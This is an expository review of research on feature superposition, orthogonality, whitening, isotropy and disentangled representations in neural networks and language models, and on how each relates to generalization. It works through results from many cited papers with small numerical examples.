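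One illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it, so features of one game don't interfere with features of the other. A method that returned five separate directions would not record that three of them belong together. Making all five orthogonal would take two more dimensions and erase the grouping.

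Ivanov and colleagues recover such groups from the matrix WWᵀ, which stays the same however we number the features. In the example, it stretches the plane of the triangle by 3/2 and the line by 2, so its eigenvalues separate the two games. But this method can't show whether a group means anything. Triangles and opposite pairs also appear in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where the features are independent and interchangeable. Someone who found a triangle in a language model would need other evidence before deciding to preserve it.

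One kind of evidence is whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together, as it does for the months, but this check would miss some useful structure. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No two cities were correlated in the data, yet the network arranged them like a map because the task required their coordinates. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and replaced over 90% of the dimensions with their averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. It fell to 22% when they removed the coordinate directions instead.

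### Does overlap produce generalization?

The idea that overlap is useful is much older than research on superposition. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued that if similar concepts have overlapping representations, what a network learns about one automatically extends to the others. In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too.

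A single training step shows how this works. Suppose a network predicts whether an animal likes onions by taking the dot product of its direction with a vector v. Learning that chimpanzees like onions adds a small multiple η of the chimpanzee direction to v. The prediction for gorillas then changes by

η(w_chimpanzee · w_gorilla)

If the dot product is 0.6, gorillas get 60% of the change, and if it is zero because the directions are orthogonal, gorillas get none. The side effects of steering depend on the same dot product, so making these two directions orthogonal removes both the side effects and the generalization. The generalization can also be wrong, since what a network learns about whales living in the sea, for example, should not extend to other mammals.

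In the map of cities, a linear probe trained on the coordinates of some cities predicted those of the others, explaining 98% of the variance. If the cities' representations had all been orthogonal to each other, the probe could have learned nothing about cities outside its training data.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* compares language models with a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline built a direction in a middle layer of two Llama models by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, at more than 0.8 for the best scales and more than 0.3 for the worst. Scales that people treat as related also had overlapping directions. The top three dimensions explained more than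 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about 9% for any three dimensions if all the directions had been orthogonal.

When the researchers steered a word along one scale, the model's ratings of that word on other scales shifted roughly in proportion to how much the scales overlapped. Steering "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, should also make the model rate it as softer. These side effects were weaker in the larger model, but so was the intended effect.

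This fits half of the 1986 claim. Related concepts overlap in language models, and changes to one carry over to others. But the study didn't test whether removing the overlap makes the model generalize worse. The method may also produce some of the overlap. "Beautiful" and "good" are both positive words, so a direction built from "beautiful" minus "ugly" probably includes a general positive-versus-negative component. The model could store that component once, at right angles to whatever is specific to beauty, and the scales for beauty and goodness would still overlap.

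Another kind of generalization may need orthogonality. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a red cube for a system that has seen only red spheres and blue cubes. In the paper's proof for concepts with two values, switching one concept always moves the representation by the same vector, and the vectors for different concepts are at right angles. This is compatible with the ape example, because chimpanzees and gorillas share most of their properties, while color and shape can vary independently, so a change in one should not affect the other. Overlap seems most useful between things that share properties, and orthogonality between properties that can vary freely.

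### Orthogonal according to which inner product?

So far, we have measured overlap by the ordinary dot product between two directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that this choice is somewhat arbitrary in the final layer of a language model. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector λ with a vector γ for that token. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, the scores and predictions stay the same, but the angles between the token vectors can change a great deal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

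We can change the reading of one concept without changing the reading of another even when their directions overlap, provided we don't steer along the same direction that we read. Suppose we read one concept along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1)/√2. These directions have a dot product of 0.71, so steering along the first changes both readings. Steering along (1, −1) instead changes the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

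Changing the inner product can make linearly independent directions orthogonal, but a space of m dimensions has at most m such directions. With more than m features, some directions are linear combinations of others, and no inner product makes them all orthogonal. A better inner product can therefore remove apparent overlap between a few concepts without removing superposition.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary freely are orthogonal, and call it causal. For example, we can change a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. They reason that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French tells us almost nothing about its gender. From this they derive the formula

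⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. This is the same as first whitening the token vectors, so that all dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then taking the ordinary dot product. The formula is one choice among many that would satisfy their conditions.

In a test of 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, most pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Steering from "male" to "female" after phrases like "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king" but did not make the model more likely to capitalize the word.

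The near-zero values alone are weak evidence, since random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal. The overlaps are more informative. The English-to-French direction barely overlapped with the French-to-Spanish direction under the ordinary dot product, but overlapped clearly under the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product still worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 but failed to reflect meaning in another model, Gemma-2B. Penalizing ordinary dot products could therefore push apart concepts that were already separate under the causal inner product, and miss others that overlapped.

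### Animals and mammals

Some concepts can't vary independently because one includes the other. In a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds. They prove from this requirement that, under the causal inner product, the "animal" vector is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal" and to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".

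The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it, so the two vectors must overlap. If they were made orthogonal, steering toward "mammal" would no longer steer toward "animal", although every mammal is an animal. Separating "animal" from whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals would do less damage. The two parts could then change independently, and the model would still represent mammals as animals.

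Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. For most of the noun categories in Gemma-2B, words left out of the estimate projected onto the category's vector about as the theory predicts. The prediction failed when the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, so the category vectors capture something about meaning. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical arrangement to the statistics of which words occur together, much as Prieto and colleagues do for the circular arrangement of the months.

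The orthogonality itself is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Simple averages show how this can happen. Suppose 100 words have orthogonal vectors of equal length. The average of all 100 is exactly orthogonal to the difference between that average and the average of any ten of them, even if the words have nothing in common. The two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.32. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than an average, but a right angle of this kind can come from one list of words containing another, whether or not the model represents the hierarchy.

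## Does whitening harm generalization?

The causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the token vectors before measuring the angles between them, which leaves the model unchanged. Researchers also whiten a network's inputs, its hidden layers or the embeddings it produces, and this often speeds up learning. Whether it harms generalization depends largely on how much data there is and whether the directions with the most variance are also the most useful.

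Whitening doesn't remove superposition. For example, it would leave the overlaps in the pentagon unchanged. Experiments with whitening therefore measure the harm from decorrelation, which may differ from the harm from separating features.

### What a network can learn from its inputs

The strongest result against whitening is a theorem by Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. It applies to networks whose first layer is dense, meaning every input feeds into every neuron in that layer. Let the n training examples be the columns of a matrix X with d rows, one per input dimension. The first layer computes Z = WX, and the rest of the network, which can have any structure, receives only Z. The initial weights W are random and isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction.

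The proof shows that training depends on the inputs only through the matrix

K = XᵀX

which contains the dot product of every pair of examples. Before training, rotating all the inputs together would not change the probability distribution of Z, because W has no preferred direction. The distribution can therefore depend only on what a rotation preserves, namely the lengths of the examples and the angles between them, and K contains all of these.

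Gradient descent then subtracts ηGXᵀ from W at each step, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. Since Z = WX, this changes Z by

−ηGXᵀX = −ηGK

So the inputs affect each step only through K. The later layers receive only Z, so their weights also depend on the inputs only through K. The same is true of predictions on test examples if K also includes those examples' dot products.

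Whitening removes information from K. The matrix XXᵀ, which records how the input dimensions vary together, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K, and whitening sets all of them to 1. If there are no more examples than dimensions, and no example is a linear combination of the others, all of K's eigenvalues become 1, so K is the identity matrix. Every example then has length one and is at right angles to every other. Two photos of the same dog are as different as photos of a dog and a truck, so the network can't learn from the photos which ones belong together.

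### Whitening with and without the test data

The harm to generalization depends on which examples we use to compute the whitening transformation. If we use the training and test examples together, and there are no more examples in total than dimensions, every test example becomes orthogonal to every training example. The network's predictions then contain no information about the correct test labels.

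In practice, we would normally use only the training examples. The later layers, which usually hold most of the parameters, still can't learn anything from the training inputs. But a test example can overlap with training examples, so its first-layer activations change during training by

(change in Z for the training examples) × (their dot products with the test example)

This allows a limited kind of generalization, in which the network blends what it has learned about individual training examples.

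Wadia and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per photo. They trained three-layer dense networks on the photos, and linear models on 512 features that a random convolutional network extracted from the photos. When they whitened training and test data together, both kinds of model performed at chance if there were fewer examples than dimensions. Whitening based on the training data alone gave better results, but still worse than no whitening. For the dense networks, a performance gap of 20% remained at the largest dataset size, which had more than ten examples per dimension.

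The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, whose first layer processes small patches of an image. Wadia and colleagues found that whitening harmed a wide residual network, a common convolutional design, but its accuracy began to recover before the number of examples reached the number of dimensions. They suggest that an architecture suited to images can partly make up for the lost information. This seems reasonable, since a convolutional layer doesn't have to learn from K that neighboring pixels belong together.

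Whitening did speed up training on large datasets, where the dense networks needed about a hundredth as many passes through the data to reach the same training accuracy.

### The order in which a network learns

A linear model shows where both the speed and the harm come from. If its weights start at zero, then after training for a time t, it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−vt)

of the correct weight for a direction in which the inputs have variance v. It therefore learns high-variance directions first. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so the model learns them all equally fast. For two directions with variances of 10 and 0.1:

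| Training | High-variance direction learned | Low-variance direction learned |
|---|---|---|
| Unwhitened, t = 0.3 | 95% | 3% |
| Unwhitened, t = 30 | 100% | 95% |
| Whitened, t = 0.3 | 26% | 26% |
| Whitened, t = 3 | 95% | 95% |

Whitening makes it ten times faster to learn both directions, but the model can no longer learn the first while mostly ignoring the second. If there are more examples than dimensions and training continues long enough, the whitened and unwhitened models eventually make the same predictions. The difference matters because people usually stop training when validation performance is best.

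Stopping early protects against noise when the high-variance directions are the useful ones. If the training labels contain random errors, fitting a direction completely adds the same expected error to the predictions whatever the direction's variance. Suppose this error is 0.2, and the high-variance direction explains 10 units of the variation in the labels while the low-variance direction explains only 0.1. Fitting the low-variance direction completely then adds more error than it removes. Without whitening, we can stop training when the model has learned the high-variance direction but little of the other, which gives an error of about 0.29. With whitening, the lowest achievable error is about 0.38.

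Learning high-variance directions first is a disadvantage when the useful signal has low variance. The overall brightness of a photo may vary a lot without helping to identify what the photo shows, while a small detail such as the shape of an ear is informative. If the high-variance direction explains nothing and the low-variance direction explains 2.5 units, the unwhitened model fits noise in the first long before it learns the second. Its lowest error is about 0.39, while the whitened model reaches 0.34 in about a thirteenth of the time.

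### More data and milder whitening

Whitening should do less harm when examples far outnumber dimensions. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to capture everything in the inputs that can affect the predictions. With more examples than dimensions, the counts are

nd − d(d − 1)/2 without whitening

(n − d)d with whitening

The difference is d(d + 1)/2, the number of separate entries in the covariance matrix that whitening erases. This loss stays the same as the dataset grows. For photos with 3,072 dimensions, it is a third of the total with 6,144 examples but about 3% with 50,000.

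The 20% gap on CIFAR-10 shows that this count can be misleading. The erased numbers determine the order of learning, so they may matter more than their share suggests. Still, language models train on trillions of tokens and have only thousands of dimensions, so they are far from the case where whitening prevents generalization. The theorem is more relevant to a small classifier trained on a few thousand examples of a model's activations.

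Partial whitening can keep some of the original order. Wadia and colleagues tested this with second-order optimization, a family of training methods that use the curvature of the loss. In a linear model, the best-known of these, Newton's method, has the same effect as whitening the data. A regularized version learns a direction of variance v at a speed proportional to

v / ((1 − r)v + r)

where r = 0 corresponds to full whitening and r = 1 to ordinary gradient descent. At r = 0.5, the directions with variances of 10 and 0.1 differ in speed by a factor of 10 instead of 100. On 10,240 photos from CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network needed fewer steps than with gradient descent at every r below 1, and at intermediate values it also had a lower test loss.

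### Whitened sentence embeddings

Other researchers whiten the sentence embeddings that a language model produces, without changing the model itself. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) did this for eight models and then trained simple classifiers on seven datasets, for tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. Average accuracy fell for all eight models. Only one of the 56 combinations of model and dataset improved, by 0.14 points.

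The losses were 2.5 to 4 points for models with 768 dimensions, 7 points for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 14 to 15 points for three models with 4,096. We would expect this if the classifiers had too few examples for the number of dimensions. On customer reviews, which had 3,777 examples, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90% to 61%. On the three datasets with more than 10,000 examples, it fell by only 10 or 11 points. A dataset of 1,513 paraphrases doesn't fit the pattern, because accuracy fell by only 5 points, although it started at only 72%. The models also differ in other ways besides their dimensions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

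Whitening often helps in measuring how similar two sentences are. *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings with human ratings on seven datasets. Whitening raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.68 for BERT, an early language model, and from 0.60 to 0.68 for the related model RoBERTa. It barely helped a model already trained on matching sentences, and on one of the seven datasets it made all four models tested worse. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA but not for several models further trained on sentence embeddings.

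These similarity tests don't involve training a classifier, so whitening can't make learning harder. It can also correct a weakness of cosine similarity. The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. If we subtract their average, (10, 0), the similarity becomes −1. Whitening includes this subtraction, which alone may account for some of its benefit. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) makes a similar point about earlier work that credited such gains to more even variance.

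Whitening's gains on similarity benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks. Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) report in *Just Rank* that whitening raised BERT's score on one similarity benchmark from 47 to 72 but lowered its accuracy on two sentiment tasks, from 85% to 80% on one and from 80% to 78% on the other. They found that the benchmark improvement came mainly from pairs of sentences with little in common, and that it disappeared when they measured similarity by distance instead of cosine.

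### Clusters and even variance

Embeddings are isotropic if they have the same variance in every direction, as they do after whitening. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and colleagues, 2024) argues that isotropy conflicts with classification. A linear classifier works best when examples of the same class are close together, while isotropy requires examples to be spread out evenly. When the researchers adjusted embeddings to improve classification on four tasks, the clusters became sharper and isotropy fell.

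Embeddings can form clusters and still be isotropic. For example, four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same variance in every direction. Clustering and isotropy conflict when there are far fewer classes than dimensions. The centers of ten clusters span at most nine dimensions, so if the clusters are tight, the other 759 dimensions of a 768-dimensional BERT embedding have almost no variance. Whitening inflates those dimensions until they vary as much as the nine useful ones. Next-token prediction doesn't meet this condition, because its classes are tokens, and there are more tokens than dimensions.

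### Isotropy penalties in language models

Rudman and Eickhoff changed isotropy inside language models during training. They used a score that is 1 when variance is equal in all directions and 0 when a single direction contains all of it. Their method, I-STAR, adds the penalty

λ(1 − score)

to the training loss, using activations from every layer. A positive λ makes the activations more isotropic and a negative λ makes them less so.

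Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives on nine language tasks. More isotropy usually reduced performance. With a negative λ, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task. Most gains were below one point, and choosing the best λ for each task favored I-STAR in the comparison. They also caution that a model has little time to reorganize its activations during fine-tuning, so a penalty applied throughout pretraining might have a different effect.

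Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, came closer to that test. They continued pretraining nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on ten African languages, using I-STAR to make the final layer more isotropic. Average scores stayed within 0.2 points of those from ordinary training. But the isotropy score rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is only weak evidence that strong decorrelation is harmless. A penalty on the cosine similarity between token activations changed the geometry more and slightly improved the larger models' average scores.

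A more drastic intervention did much more damage. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models answering multiple-choice questions. In each model, isotropy dropped sharply at a particular layer, just as the activations formed clusters for the different answers. Removing the ten directions with the most variance at that layer prevented the drop and cut accuracy by up to 40%, although one model, Qwen3-8B, largely recovered in later layers. The same intervention had little effect in the three preceding layers.

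The experiment shows that high-variance directions can contain information the model needs, but not that isotropy itself was harmful. If the model has just written its answer into a few high-variance directions, removing them deletes the answer. Whitening would shrink those directions but keep their contents.

Isotropy is also a poor guide to a model's performance when nobody has deliberately changed it. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained 108 small models and found that the isotropy of their output token vectors varied little between models that performed well and models that performed badly.

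### Decorrelation inside networks

The best results for decorrelation come from hidden layers. Batch normalization, a standard technique, gives each neuron's output an average of zero and a variance of one over a small batch of examples. In 2018, Lei Huang and colleagues introduced decorrelated batch normalization, which also removes correlations between neurons. It improved the accuracy of residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. In 2024, Dalm and colleagues reported that decorrelating the inputs to every layer made deep residual networks train more than twice as fast, with higher test accuracy.

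These results are compatible with the theorem. The network still receives unwhitened images, so the information in K is available to its first layer. Large image collections also provide far more examples than a layer has dimensions. Decorrelated batch normalization can also whiten small groups of neurons separately, which leaves the correlations between groups intact.

Self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data, uses decorrelation for a different purpose. A common approach trains a network to give similar embeddings to two distorted versions of the same image. The network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. Barlow Twins, a method from 2021, computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between coordinate i of the first version's embedding and coordinate j of the second's, and minimizes

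Σ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + β Σ Cᵢⱼ²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different coordinates and β sets its weight. The first term makes each coordinate agree across the two versions. The second discourages coordinates from repeating one another, since otherwise they could all record the brightness of the image. VICReg, a related method, uses separate terms to keep each coordinate's variance above a minimum and to reduce the correlations between coordinates.

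*WhitenedCSE* (Zhuo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) whitened random groups of dimensions while training BERT to produce sentence embeddings, and raised its average score on sentence-similarity tasks from 76.3 to 78.8. Part of the gain came from training on several differently whitened copies of each sentence.

Barlow Twins and VICReg penalize correlations in the output of an extra network, which researchers discard after training. They keep the representation from an earlier layer, where the coordinates can remain correlated. Decorrelation can therefore help a network learn a good representation even if that representation remains correlated.

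## Do disentangled representations generalize better?

Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, but each one can still mix several concepts. A disentangled representation keeps independent factors, such as an object's size and position, in separate coordinates. This has helped networks learn some tasks from fewer examples and ignore irrelevant factors, but it has not reliably helped them handle new combinations of familiar factors.

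### How a β-VAE separates factors

Much of this research uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). An encoder turns an image x into a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each of a few coordinates. The model then draws a random value for each coordinate,

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε

where ε is standard normal noise, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from these values. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one setting, β, to the training objective. Their model maximizes

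(expected log-probability of x given z) − β × KL

The log-probability rewards accurate reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of z for a given image is from independent standard normal coordinates. Each coordinate contributes

½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The penalty is zero if μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 for every image, in which case the coordinate is pure noise. To carry information, a coordinate needs means that differ between images or less noise, and either one increases the penalty. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a larger β penalizes information more heavily.

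That alone doesn't explain why each factor would get its own coordinate. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this happens because the decoder needs some factors more precisely than others. Suppose it needs an object's position with a standard error of 0.1, but its size with a standard error of only 0.5. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 across the dataset, its average penalty is −ln σ, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise. With separate coordinates for position and size, the total penalty is about 3.0 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, noise in either one affects both factors equally, so both coordinates need σ = 0.1. The penalty is then 4.6 nats, so the model lowers its penalty by keeping the factors in separate coordinates.

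Higgins and colleagues tested for separation by encoding pairs of images that shared one factor and differed in the others. They used a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average difference between the encodings in a batch of pairs. The classifier was right 99% of the time for a model with β = 4, compared with 62% for an ordinary VAE.

The penalty also discards detail. Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true factors of simple images of white shapes and gradually let it use more information to draw the images. At 3.1 nats, the drawings showed only a shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position probably comes first because drawing a shape in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong. A large β can therefore make a model drop factors that affect few pixels. Higgins and colleagues found that the model mixes the factors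 again when β is too large for the coordinates to carry all the factors.

But a model can separate factors well without producing blurry images. Burgess and colleagues also trained a VAE while gradually raising a target for the KL term from 0 to 25 nats. The model separated position, size, shape, rotation and color, and its reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals.

### Why images alone are not enough

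*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can be sure of finding the true factors from unlabeled data without further assumptions. For example, two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, might each follow a standard normal distribution. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes both factors, but the new coordinates are still independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities, so we cannot determine from any number of images which pair of coordinates is the true one.

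This extends to other independent factors with continuous distributions. We can stretch each factor until it is normally distributed, rotate the result and then reverse the stretching. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on every factor. A β-VAE avoids the problem only when its inductive biases match the data. For example, if two normally distributed factors need the same precision, the rotated coordinates give no higher loss than the original ones.

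Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds for each combination. Method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. When they chose a setting using one dataset and score and applied it to a different dataset and score, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 55% of the time.

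The study also showed that penalizing dependence between the noisy values zᵢ does not necessarily reduce correlations between the means μᵢ. Most of the methods penalize the noisy values, but researchers normally use the means as the representation. As the penalty increased, the noisy values became less correlated, while the means generally became more correlated. The exception was a method that penalizes correlations between the means directly.

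Weak supervision, such as showing a model pairs of images that differ in only one factor, can get around the impossibility result. Only one of the true coordinates changes between the two images, while both rotated coordinates change, so the model can tell the true coordinates from the rotated ones.

### Learning from fewer examples

If each factor has its own coordinate, a later task should need less data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000, and found that more disentangled models did not reliably have a higher ratio. They point out that this could be because their models were not very disentangled. The task was also simple, since it only required reading out the factors.

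*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports better results on a harder task, modeled on an IQ test. Each puzzle shows eight pictures in a three-by-three grid and offers six candidates for the missing one. In every row, one to three factors, such as the object's color, stay the same. The researchers trained 360 encoders, then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's representations.

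Early in training, the reasoning networks were more accurate if their encoders were more disentangled. To solve a puzzle, a network has to compare pictures one factor at a time, which is easier if it doesn't have to unmix the factors first. The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps, which covered 640,000 puzzles at 32 new puzzles per step. After 100,000 steps, the link was no longer strong, and accuracy depended more on how well the encoder preserved the images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with weakly supervised encoders and again found a benefit only when the reasoning networks had seen relatively few examples.

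### Ignoring what doesn't matter

Separate coordinates can also help when an irrelevant factor changes. Suppose we train a model on only red cubes to predict their positions. If one coordinate contains position plus color, the color adds a constant that the model learns to subtract. A blue cube adds a different constant, so the prediction is wrong. If color has its own coordinate, the model can ignore it.

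Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues ran this kind of test in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), using images of a robot finger and a cube. The images varied in seven factors, including the angles of the finger's joints and the cube's position and color. The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs with 10, 25 or 50 coordinates on simulated images, and only the weakly supervised ones became highly disentangled.

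They then trained predictors for the other factors on images of red cubes and tested them on seven other colors, all of which the encoder had already seen. The predictors made smaller errors when the representation was more disentangled. The link was strong for decision trees, which use one coordinate at a time, and mild for neural networks, which can more easily unmix coordinates themselves.

The link was weaker when the encoder had never seen the test colors, and minor at best on about 1,800 photos of a real robot. Separate coordinates are of little use if the encoder gives them the wrong values. In these cases, adding noise to the training images helped more than disentanglement did. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photos with an average error of less than 5% of its range along each axis.

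### New combinations of familiar factors

A network that represents shape and position separately should be able to draw a familiar shape in a new place. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of VAE, with widely varying degrees of disentanglement, on images that left out some combinations, then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing ones.

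| Left out of training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination of all factors | Small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner | All models succeeded |
| Every image that combines two particular values | Squares on the right side | All models failed |
| A whole range of one factor | Any shape on the right side | All models failed |

The models passed the same tests regardless of how disentangled they were. Montero and colleagues also gave a decoder the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled, and it still failed both harder tests. When the correct output was a square on the right side, the more disentangled models drew a different shape that had appeared there in training, while the entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place.

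One likely reason is that giving the decoder separate inputs doesn't determine how it combines them. A shape's position affects which pixels it covers, so the decoder can't just add a part that depends only on shape to a part that depends only on position. If it could, images of a circle on the left, a circle on the right and a square on the left would be enough to work out a square on the right. Because it can't, its training doesn't determine what it should do with a pair of values it has never seen together.

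The problem affects classification as well as drawing. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on disentangled representations often did no better than chance on new combinations of shape and size, although classifiers were accurate on randomly chosen test images for every model.

Later work has not overturned these findings. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, call the ability of disentangled models to generalize to new combinations "extremely limited", and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalization as still unclear. Some recent research instead changes how a model uses the disentangled factors. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) introduces a method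 designed for fully disentangled inputs and reports that it generalizes better to unseen combinations than a more conventional network. Both received disentangled inputs, so disentanglement alone can't explain the improvement. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) likewise focuses on how a model turns disentangled factors into an output.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* starts from a model that already generalizes to new combinations and examines what its representation must look like. This is compatible with the findings above, because orthogonality can be necessary for this kind of generalization without being sufficient. The decoder that received the true factors had a separate input for each one and still failed.

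### Factors that occur together

In most of these datasets, the factors vary independently, which is rare in reality. People with long feet, for example, tend to be tall. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) proves that a VAE-style model with independent coordinates can't both be disentangled and perfectly match the distribution of such data. If foot length and height each had an independent coordinate, the model would generate too many short people with long feet. It fits the data better with one coordinate for overall size and another for how long the feet are relative to height, since these two can be uncorrelated.

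Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters in practice. On one dataset, they made an object's size strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Their entanglement score for this pair averaged 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. With a weak correlation it was only 0.13, and on two other datasets even strong correlations had much smaller effects. Labels for only 100 images were enough to reduce the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and weak supervision during training often produced perfect disentanglement.

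They also found that a model with entangled coordinates for size and viewing angle could still reconstruct large objects at angles where it had seen only small ones. This was an informal test on a few images, but it also suggests that generalizing to new combinations depends on more than separating the factors.

Forcing a model to represent correlated factors independently can discard information about them. Suppose foot length and height are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and one coordinate stores foot length exactly. A second coordinate that is independent of the first can capture at most 36% of the variance in height, because the other 64% is predictable from foot length. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that such a constraint lowers performance even when the model has labels for every factor.

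The paper recommends conditional independence instead. In the example, once we know a person's true foot length, the coordinate for foot length should give no further information about their height. Each coordinate can then fully encode its factor, and the representations were more robust to changes in the correlations. This distinction is useful for separating concepts in a language model, because related concepts like "December" and "Christmas" can have separate representations without being statistically independent.

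### Why these models say little about capacity

These experiments test whether separating factors is useful, but not how much capacity this requires. The models had to represent at most about seven known factors, usually with ten or more coordinates, so there was room for all of them. The factors were also always present, since every image of an object shows its size and position. Superposition mainly helps with features that are rarely active, so it would have helped little here even if dimensions had been scarce.

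The β-VAE's capacity is limited by how much information its noisy coordinates can carry, not by how many directions fit into the space. When the limit is too tight to encode every factor, the model drops the ones that contribute least to reconstruction, much as a toy model with orthogonal storage drops its least important features.

The impossibility result also applies only in part. If two features are rarely active, most inputs that contain either one contain only that one, so the activations lie mostly along two lines. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates are non-zero whenever only one feature is active, so they are no longer independent and we can detect the rotation. More generally, Pierre Comon showed in 1994 how to recover independent components from a linear mixture if they are not normally distributed. But his result assumes that there are no more components than dimensions,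 and superposition violates this assumption.

The benefits seem more likely to carry over than the costs. A monitor for deception may be trained on only a few hundred labeled examples, and separate concepts would make it easier for the monitor to ignore the topic of a conversation. But the robot experiments suggest that this would help much less on text unlike anything in the language model's training data.

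## Does less superposition make a network more robust?

The robot experiments tested whether a model still works after a harmless change, such as a cube in a new color. An attacker instead looks for the change that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Overlap between features makes such attacks much easier in toy models, but there is little evidence that reducing overlap makes them harder in larger networks.

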